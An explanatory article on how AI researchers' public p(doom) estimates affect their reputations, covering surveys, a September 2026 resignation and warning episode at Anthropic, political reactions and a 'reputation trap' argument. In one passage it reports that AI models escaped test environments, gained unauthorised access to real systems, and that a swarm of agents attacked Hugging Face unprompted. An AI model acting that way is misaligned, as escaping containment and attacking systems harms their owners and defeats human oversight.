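# The reputational cost to AI researchers of stating high estimates of catastrophe

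## What is a p(doom) estimate, and what can stating one cost?

Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about whether the technology they build could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Some dismiss the idea, while others have said in interviews, in surveys and on social media that the chance is one in ten, one in two or higher. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Stating a high one, of about 10 percent or more, may change what listeners think about AI, but it may also make them think less of the researcher. This harm to the researcher's standing is a reputational cost, and researchers who expect it have a reason to keep quiet or to say something milder than they believe.

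A Boston programmer apparently coined the term "p(doom)" in 2009, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of an AI catastrophe, later spread it. This account comes from L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, which relies on a 2023 New York Times article.

### What the number means

A p(doom) estimate expresses how strongly one person expects AI to cause a catastrophe. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Each researcher therefore arrives at a figure by weighing arguments, and well-informed people end up far apart. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes figures as high as the 99.99 percent given by Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton,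 who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and recently gave 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see this as a reason to keep the numbers out of policy. They argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that most probabilities people encounter come from tested methods, so a guess stated as a percentage gains authority it hasn't earned. Katja Grace, who leads a long-running series of surveys of AI researchers, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the guesses are probably not reliable forecasts. She collects them anyway, because governments deciding how fast to let the technology develop are already acting on guesses, and because the answers disprove the old assumption that nobody who works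 in AI is worried. I see no real conflict between these two positions.

If the speaker is candid and the listener knows which event the number refers to, a p(doom) estimate is fairly good evidence of what the speaker believes, though weak evidence about the future.

Listeners often don't know which outcome or time period a p(doom) estimate covers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a similar-sounding estimate of 10 to 25 percent. But his figure, as worded in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically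 wrong" on the scale of civilization. That could include disasters that most people survive, and it has no set date.

Paul Christiano, who invented one of the main methods for training chatbots, dealt with the problem in 2023 by giving several numbers. Two of them appear in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of a book that argues for halting AI development. Christiano gave 20 percent to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46 percent to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in some way by then. His p(doom) more than doubles depending on which outcome counts as "doom". The ten years start when such AI arrives, so turning either figure into a risk by 2035, say, requires a separate forecast of that date. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's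 human extinction warning*, reported that by September 2026 Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Listeners could interpret "meaningful risk" as almost any percentage.

Figures also differ in what they assume about efforts to prevent the catastrophe. A single number can hide the assumption. As If Anyone Builds It points out, one person may give a high figure because the world mostly cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because the world could prevent it but will not. An estimate that takes no particular response for granted has to average over the case in which society acts and the case in which it does not:

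p(doom) = P(doom | action) × P(action) + P(doom | no action) × P(no action)

Suppose a researcher thinks the probability of catastrophe is 40 percent if nobody acts and 5 percent if governments and companies do, and that there is an 80 percent chance they will act. Her overall p(doom) is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.2, or 12 percent. She could truthfully tell a journalist 5, 12 or 40 percent, depending on the question.

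The assumption makes a large difference to real estimates too. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over five years. They gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual, and only five if society adopts pragmatic mitigations. (Their threshold for catastrophe, around a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, lies far below doom.)

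### What AI researchers believe

The best-known survey figures come from Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, which surveys authors at leading AI conferences and received 2,778 responses in October 2023. A random subset of 1,321 respondents gave a probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which compares these answers with those of chatbots, reports that the middle 90 percent ran from 0 to 70 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

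AI Impacts replaced those figures in September 2026, when it published the results of a repeat survey run in December 2024. The median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25. The commentator Richard Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the lower quartile was 1 percent. People like round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10, and the small rise in the mean suggests that this happened. Still, a researcher who says 10 percent is now at the median of those surveyed, while 70 percent is near the top of the range.

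Critics have attacked the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions came from a "doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Wording can affect the answers. AI Impacts cites an experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude lower after they saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X", though Grace knows of no replication. The choice of respondents matters too. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a nearly identical question was between 40 and 60 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)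 attributes the difference from the survey partly to self-selection and partly to the added word "unimpeded".

Self-selection probably distorted the AI Impacts figures less. Only 10 percent of the researchers it contacted in 2024 replied, and staff of the leading companies, who now publish less, are probably underrepresented. But in 2023, respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5 percent, so replies from people already alarmed about AI cannot explain that figure.

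In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 experts, asking for opinions rather than probabilities. Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The shares add up to 120 percent, so at least about a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements. Someone can take the danger seriously and still think that a colleague who gives a high estimate is exaggerating it.

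A University College London survey asked researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by topic. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, while existential risk got 3.4 percent. These results seem at first to contradict the AI Impacts figures. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes from the existential risk share that talk of extinction misrepresents the field. Tech Brew (2025) points out that the fieldwork took place in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models arrived.

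The result is compatible with a median of 5 or 10 percent, because a person can give extinction that probability and still worry more about something else. A researcher who puts extinction at 5 percent may well name misinformation, which is already here, as the chief worry. If all 3,718 respondents had reasoned this way, none would have named extinction, and the median p(doom) would have been 5 percent. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, the problem of getting AI to act on human values and remain under human direction, which overlaps with existential risk. The London figures do show that few researchers are preoccupied with extinction, so a colleague who keeps raising it is unusual, even with a typical p(doom).

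### How the subject gained standing

In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The subject nevertheless stayed on the fringe of academic AI until two events in May 2023 changed its standing. Hinton left Google and, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), did so to speak freely about the risks. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, one sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

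The sentence contains no probability. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, whose estimate was about 20 percent, signed it, and so did Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, whose estimate was above 80 percent. Signing allowed researchers to voice the worry alongside prominent scientists without defending a figure. By October 2026, such figures had become familiar too. The economist Tim Harford called the term p(doom) "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), a column that mocks the practice of making up a number.

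### Charges and audiences

People who state high estimates face three main charges. One is that the speaker is a crank, someone whose judgement on the subject is worthless. A respondent in Field's survey dismissed a text on AI risk with the words "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." People often make the same charge without an argument by calling the speaker a "doomer".

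Critics who accuse a researcher of fear-mongering object to frightening people with a guess, though they may still grant that the researcher is competent and sincere. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone, and objects to sweeping forecasts made with unwarranted certainty. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the 2023 survey because he thinks vague talk of extinction draws attention away from more urgent harms.

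Other critics say the speaker stands to gain money, attention or favourable regulation. AI Impacts has faced this charge because some of its funding comes from backers of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and counts AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Some researchers told Scientific American that this funding may have shaped the survey questions. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct.

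Evidence about AI can rebut the charge that a researcher is a crank, and careful wording can weaken the charge of fear-mongering, but neither does much to counter suspicion about the researcher's motives. The accusations also fit together badly, because calling someone a crank implies that he believes what he says, which may not be true of someone seeking money.

How much a charge hurts a researcher depends on who believes it. Peers referee papers and sit on hiring committees, so a researcher's career can suffer if they think the researcher has poor judgement. Employers control pay and promotion, and a warning about AI from a company's own staff reflects on its products. Government officials choose whom to consult, and have reason to ask whether a company researcher's alarm serves the company. Members of the public have no direct power over most researchers, but they can ridicule or distrust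 them. They usually see the estimate in a headline, which may leave out the outcome it refers to and the conditions attached to it.

One statement can therefore raise a researcher's standing with some people and lower it with others. Field asked respondents to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry professionals 3.57. The safety group had only about ten members, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a p(doom) estimate of 30 percent would sound ordinary to safety researchers and eccentric to industry professionals.

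### Reputation and contract

Contracts and laws can also keep researchers quiet. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, which an employee may sign on joining or leaving. A confidentiality agreement forbids the disclosure of company secrets. Breaking either can lead to a lawsuit or the loss of money. Such agreements usually protect a particular firm, so a researcher who puts the risk from AI in general at 30 percent may break neither, while one who explains the figure by describing an employer's unreleased model may break both. A company can release its staff from a contract, and a legislature can make the contract unenforceable, but neither can control what colleagues think of a researcher.

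The two pressures are hard to tell apart from outside. An employee who says nothing may fear ridicule, a lawsuit or an awkward conversation with a manager, or may simply think the risk is low. Hinton's departure from Google so that he could speak freely suggests that his job constrained him, but it doesn't show whether he was held back by a contract, loyalty to Google or concern for his reputation.

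## What happened when Anthropic researchers stated their fears in September 2026?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. In the first post he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In the third he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear in private.

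Coxon gave no probability and was reporting what other people believed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and was not resigning, confirmed his account within minutes. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Hubinger said that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Joe Benton, also a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

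Hubinger and Coxon both qualified the claim when they had space to elaborate. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reports that Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he feared superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. But his statements about timing became more alarming as the interviews went on. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic call the next year or two "crunch time".

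He was milder about Anthropic in an interview than on X, where he had written that neither company was acting responsibly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about the corners it would have to cut under pressure to race.

### Why this warning spread

Coxon's first post had 115 million views within a day and 169 million by 13 September, according to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) and Axios. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and drew about 1 million. Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's and well over a hundred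 times as many as Sharma's.

The view count is for the first post in Coxon's thread, about gambling with lives. The post saying that AI could "kill us all" had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it on 10 September, about a fifth of the first post's count a day earlier. Newspapers and broadcasters then put the extinction claim in their headlines, so most people who heard it probably did not get it from the thread.

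One explanation for the difference is that the danger had recently become easier to picture. PBS reported that over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In the worst case, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, the columnist Yglesias (2026) admits that he thought little of the resignation at first, having heard such warnings for years, and he links the breach to the resignation becoming a national story. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which he argues the breach and a run of AI breakthroughs had dried out by September.

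Lichtenberg puts more weight on hostility to the data centres that run AI. Several pollsters found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71 percent opposed having one nearby. Voters angry about electricity bills had a reason to listen to someone attacking AI companies. The theory explains Leike's smaller audience better than Sharma's. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, yet he reached far fewer people than Leike had in 2024, when data centres were hardly a political issue. His warning was vaguer than the other two, which may be part of the reason.

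Chance may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg draws on the work of Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, and they keep hearing it because others find it plausible. A small accident of timing or a few early reposts from large accounts can start one. A cascade spreads a true warning as readily as a false one, so 169 million views are not evidence that Coxon is more credible than Leike was. Nor do they show that anyone agreed with him, since people also share posts to mock them.

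The early reposts were not entirely accidental. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert calls this opportunistic and normal, and thinks nobody involved expected the result.

According to paddo, the replies explain more than any of this. Colleagues had stayed silent after earlier resignations, but this time the head of alignment science agreed and gave a number. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called the episode a preference cascade, in which people who have been hiding an opinion reveal it once they see others doing so. But AI company staff had already spoken out in July, when more than 1,100 of them, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the US government to support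 tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter caused much less stir, but it used policy language, while Hubinger wrote about AI killing all humans. His bluntness may have mattered as much as his seniority, though the two effects can't be separated from a single case.

### Support and dismissal from other experts

Several researchers outside Anthropic backed the warning. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote that she too thought the industry needed to slow down, and said she was speaking for herself, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was a "not unreasonable" estimate of the risk of extinction. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said Coxon was right that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. In a statement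 that Common Dreams quotes, he said that working out how to stop that had been "literally my day job".

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die", in remarks quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He and Hinton had both already given high estimates years earlier. Their support shows that others share Coxon's views, but not how many. Lambert, who talks to many people at the companies, says a substantial group shares those views, but he isn't sure it is a majority.

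Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, told Business Insider that he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. He wrote on his blog that Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but had given a "disconcerting (and plausible) firsthand perspective" on how two leading companies think. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall takes this to mean that Marcus finds the warning too early but not implausible, though in that sentence Marcus calls only Coxon's picture of the companies plausible. Marshall was harsher about the numbers, and likened researchers comparing their probabilities of extinction to students talking late at night in a dormitory.

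Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, treated the researchers' sincerity as a reason to distrust them. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that Anthropic and OpenAI will not manage it. Their staff believe otherwise, he says, and people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. He cites the Hugging Face attack as an example. He argues that government should intervene because employees who calmly announce that their product may kill billions, and keep building it, are "far too weird" for anyone to expect them to behave reasonably.

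Part of that judgement depends on Newport's technical claim. If superintelligence is within reach, fearing it is not eccentric, and his case against trusting these people is much weaker. The rest of the judgement still holds, because it is strange to believe in a 10 percent chance of extinction and carry on. Coxon had answered this in his thread, where he said that staff at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must build superintelligence first. He resigned because he no longer accepted that reasoning.

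Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he vouches for Coxon's good intentions. He writes that many people at the leading companies work with "a religious energy" and have lost touch with how they sound to everyone else. He also fears that those who want AI to advance as fast as possible may now dismiss every safety concern as the delusion of "doomers". If they do, one researcher's high p(doom) could damage the standing of others who never gave a high estimate and worry about cyberattacks, not extinction.

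Some critics objected to what Coxon left out, not to his forecast. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that he had not told the public what to do. He had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable, but that is a matter for governments. Security experts interviewed for Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. Others read Hubinger's post as marketing by a company about to sell shares to the public. Coxon had tried to prevent that charge by writing that this was "not a marketing stunt" and pointing out that he had left before his own shares vested.

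### The response in Washington

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, promised legislation to pause AI development and invited colleagues to a briefing on its dangers. Cruz's reaction is better evidence of the warning's effect, because Sanders had been drafting his bill before Coxon resigned. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, used the episode to promote a bipartisan bill on the oversight of advanced models. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

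Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He described Coxon's message as every fear about AI gathered into one well-written tweet, and said that markets, cooperation within the industry and work with government could reduce the harms. Michael was not a neutral judge, because the Defense Department was in a court dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. He said at the same event that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from the company. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, took the claims seriously. He wrote that Anthropic's share offering must stop until someone had investigated them, which could have been expensive for the company.

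On 14 September President Donald Trump called the fears a hoax. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją* reports the remark alongside appeals for a slowdown from Sanders and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. Trump also rejected slowing down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Trump's tone then changed. In early October he set up a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Zvi greeted the appointment with relief in *AI #189*. In November Trump said that he didn't mind guardrails if they left the United States well placed against China, according to Reuters, and Bloomberg reported him telling foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" needing careful management. He still opposed what he called robust regulation. The researchers don't deserve all the credit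 for this change, because the heads of the largest AI companies had by then asked for a slower pace too.

Attacks on the people giving warnings continued through October. Mowshowitz reported more insiders speaking out, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, and a campaign against anyone connected with AI safety, especially effective altruism. He thinks the campaigners wanted to stop others from speaking out by associating concern about AI with a disliked group. Mowshowitz is a committed supporter of AI safety, so this is one side's account of its opponents.

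### How Anthropic answered

Anthropic did not disown its staff or adopt their figure. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been open about AI bringing enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, and that it was building models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. The company could easily have distanced itself from Hubinger by saying that he spoke only for himself.

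Dario Amodei, the chief executive, went further. In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI has begun to speed up the building of the next AI and because a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-level access, which Anthropic immediately committed to; common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries; and as much coordination as possible with authoritarian governments. He stresses that pacing does not mean halting. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

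The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He also said that Coxon "wasn't calling out us" but the industry as a whole, which was a generous reading, since Coxon's thread had named Anthropic and called it irresponsible. paddo argued that Amodei lost nothing by agreeing, because he accepted the diagnosis and rejected the remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects that the head of the company winning the race should not set the race's speed.

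Amodei no longer wanted to give a p(doom). NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports that he said in the CNN interview that he used to talk in "unconditional probabilities" because they were an easy way to say that things might go wrong. He now preferred to talk about the choices that raise or lower the risk. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

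The objection is fair, but Amodei could answer it with separate numbers for good and bad choices, and he gives neither. A listener who remembers his earlier 25 percent can't tell whether he has become more or less worried. He may have come to find the number unhelpful, and his remark on CNN that he had "already said" this suggests that he thought so before Coxon resigned. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, offers the less charitable explanation that Amodei has to maintain that careful management can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building the technology itself.

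With the November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits on self-improving AI, and announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

### Whether the public believed it

Public First, a research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk of it, 26 percent saw a moderate risk, and 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. A pause in AI development was favoured by 48 percent and opposed by 31 percent.

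These answers can't be credited to Coxon and Hubinger, because many Americans already held such views. In a late 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo, reported by Android Central, 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Yet when The Argument, a magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, only 27 percent thought extinction from AI was likely. The pollsters worded their questions differently and sampled different groups, so opinion probably did not halve in a few months and then recover. Nobody can say how many minds the warnings changed without a poll that asked the same question just before and just after 8 September.

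Before the resignation, at least, the belief that AI could end humanity had little political weight. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* points out that only 6 percent of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. The belief has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 percent. A researcher who states a high estimate now speaks to an audience that is starting to divide along party lines.

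All these questions were about AI rather than what people thought of the researchers. Someone can believe that AI is dangerous and still distrust a person who builds it and says so.

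## Is it reasonable to trust someone less because they give an alarming estimate?

A listener who hears a researcher put the chance of AI catastrophe at 50 percent usually cannot check the estimate, because the arguments are technical and the event has not happened. The listener can still consider what sort of person tends to give such an estimate, and think better or worse of the researcher as a result. People often judge speakers this way, and it is not a fallacy. When a new dentist wants to pull out six healthy-looking teeth, the patient gets evidence about both the teeth and the dentist.

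### Judging a speaker by a claim

How much the listener learns about the researcher depends on how often reliable and unreliable people say the same thing. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 2 percent of credentialed researchers are unreliable, meaning that their judgement about AI risk is worthless. Of these, 60 percent publicly give a figure of 50 percent or more. Only 5 percent of reliable researchers do. Out of 1,000 researchers, then, 20 are unreliable and 12 of them give the high figure, while 980 are reliable and 49 of them give it. That makes 61 speakers, of whom 12, or about 20 percent, are unreliable. Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

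P(unreliable | high figure) = (0.60 × 0.02) / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.20

Hearing the estimate raises the listener's probability that the researcher is unreliable from 2 percent to 20 percent, so some loss of trust is reasonable. But four out of five people who give that estimate are still reliable, so dismissing the researcher as a crank is a large overreaction.

Now suppose that 30 percent of reliable researchers give such a figure, and that the listener knows it. Then 294 reliable researchers and 12 unreliable ones give high figures, so the chance that a researcher who gives one is unreliable is 12 in 306, or about 4 percent. The only change from the previous case is that more reliable researchers give high figures. If reliable and unreliable researchers gave high figures equally often, hearing one would not help the listener judge the speaker's reliability.

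Real listeners have to guess these shares, and many probably guess too low. Slightly more than half of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If half of reliable researchers would say "10 percent", and 60 percent of unreliable ones would, hearing it raises the chance that the speaker is unreliable from 2 percent to about 2.4 percent. Hubinger's statement was stronger, because he meant the death of all humans within ten years and the survey question was broader. Figures of 50 percent or more are rarer, though about one respondent in twenty gave 70 percent or above in the 2023 survey. Listeners also hear only public statements, and people may give answers in a survey that they would not give in public.

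Disagreeing with one's whole profession is usually a bad sign, and outsiders rely on this sign most. Hanania points out that it is not much use here, because outsiders can generally trust a consensus of experts, but AI researchers don't have one. A quarter of them put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent or less and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more, so a researcher has to give a very high estimate to be clearly out of line.

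A listener's trust in the researcher also depends on the listener's own opinion of the danger. Someone who finds extinction absurd will assume that sensible people rarely predict it and will count the prediction against the researcher, while someone who already finds it plausible will take the prediction as a sign of good sense. Both reason consistently, even though the same prediction moves their opinions further apart.

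The example covers only speakers who believe their own estimate, not those who might exaggerate for money or attention. It also shows how a careful listener should react, and real audiences may react differently.

### The reputation trap

Reliable researchers who expect to lose standing by giving a high estimate may stop giving one. Suppose the share of reliable researchers who give one falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, leaving about 10 of them alongside the 12 unreliable ones. More than half of the people still giving high estimates are then unreliable. Listeners are now right to distrust them, and the next reliable researcher has even more reason to keep quiet, whether or not the high estimates are correct.

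In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher of science Huw Price (2022) describes a "reputation trap", a subject that scientists can't examine with an open mind without risking their reputations. His main example is cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced signs of nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, in a simple apparatus at room temperature. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and cold fusion became widely known as bad science. Price thinks the reasoning since then has been circular. Scientists ignore new results because they "know" that cold fusion is pseudoscience, and they know this because the experiments failed decades ago.

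Price gives several examples from the field and from his own experience. A physics journal declined to send a theoretical paper on cold fusion out for review. A physicist on the committee for an anthology of science writing vetoed one of Price's articles about it. Technology forecasters at a large national organisation told him they could not get cold fusion listed even as an unlikely possibility. A scientist at a US Navy laboratory said others who had tried such work considered it "a career ender".

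Price had already met this problem in the study of catastrophic risk. In spring 2012 he was planning a research centre at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He told Rees that people regarded some of their proposed subjects as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project was important, since a serious risk might be getting too little attention for just that reason. The founders decided that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk should act as a "reputational counterweight". It would use the reputations of Cambridge and the centre's distinguished supporters to make neglected subjects more respectable, so that researchers could find out which subjects mattered.

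In the terms of the worked example, a counterweight increases the number of reliable people whom listeners know to be discussing a subject. The Statement on AI Risk did this for AI on a far larger scale in May 2023. Later that year, Price pointed out in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the people raising the alarm were no longer fringe figures. They included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had given the BBC's Reith Lectures. The risk of extinction from AI has therefore largely escaped the trap, but very high estimates of it may not have, because the Statement gives no number and so does not protect the reputations of people who say 70 percent.

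From the outside, a true claim caught in a reputation trap looks just like a false one that has earned its bad reputation. Price concedes that far more fringe proposals have come to nothing than have won acceptance, and that reputation traps usually help science by keeping it stable. He cites Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who were ridiculed before they won a Nobel Prize for discovering that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, but people remember such cases partly because they are rare.

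Cold fusion is also an awkward example for Price's argument. In 2015 he was impressed by Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a reactor producing useful amounts of heat. Several critics bet Price, at long odds, that neither Rossi nor a Californian company called Brillouin Energy would produce fairly convincing evidence within three years. In 2019 the three physicists judging the bet decided in the critics' favour. By then Price accepted that there was evidence of dishonesty in Rossi's dealings with an American backer. Also in 2019, a team funded by Google reported in *Nature* that it had found no sign of cold fusion.

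Price still defends his view, saying that the judges were more open than some of his opponents to taking the field seriously, and that Google's team evidently thought the search worthwhile. In his 2022 paper he gave a probability of at least 80 percent to a Japanese company's claim that its devices produce heat that chemistry cannot explain. A sceptic can fairly reply that most physicists avoided Rossi because of the field's bad reputation, while Price took him seriously for years because he kept an open mind.

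A good reputation is also only a rough guide to whether a claim is true. In 2011 a physicist friend of Price found a report of particles travelling faster than light more believable than Rossi's reactor, because the report came from respectable scientists. The report turned out to be wrong because someone on their team had failed to tighten an optical lead.

### The cost of being wrong

Even if the physicists were right about cold fusion, they may have been wrong to ignore it. That depends on what investigating it would have cost and what they would have missed if the effect had been real. Price thinks a few wasted research grants would matter little compared with losing a clean source of energy. He argues similarly that dismissing a true warning of catastrophe does far more harm than heeding a false one.

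He takes the principle from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that institutions already set their standards of proof by the cost of each mistake. An emergency room treats many people who are not having a heart attack in order to avoid sending home one who is. A criminal court acquits some guilty people in order to avoid convicting the innocent. The rule can be written down. Let p be the chance that a warning is true, L the loss if it is true and nobody acts, and C the cost of acting. If acting would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile when

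p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

If a disaster would cost a thousand times as much as the precaution, people should take the precaution whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 1,000.

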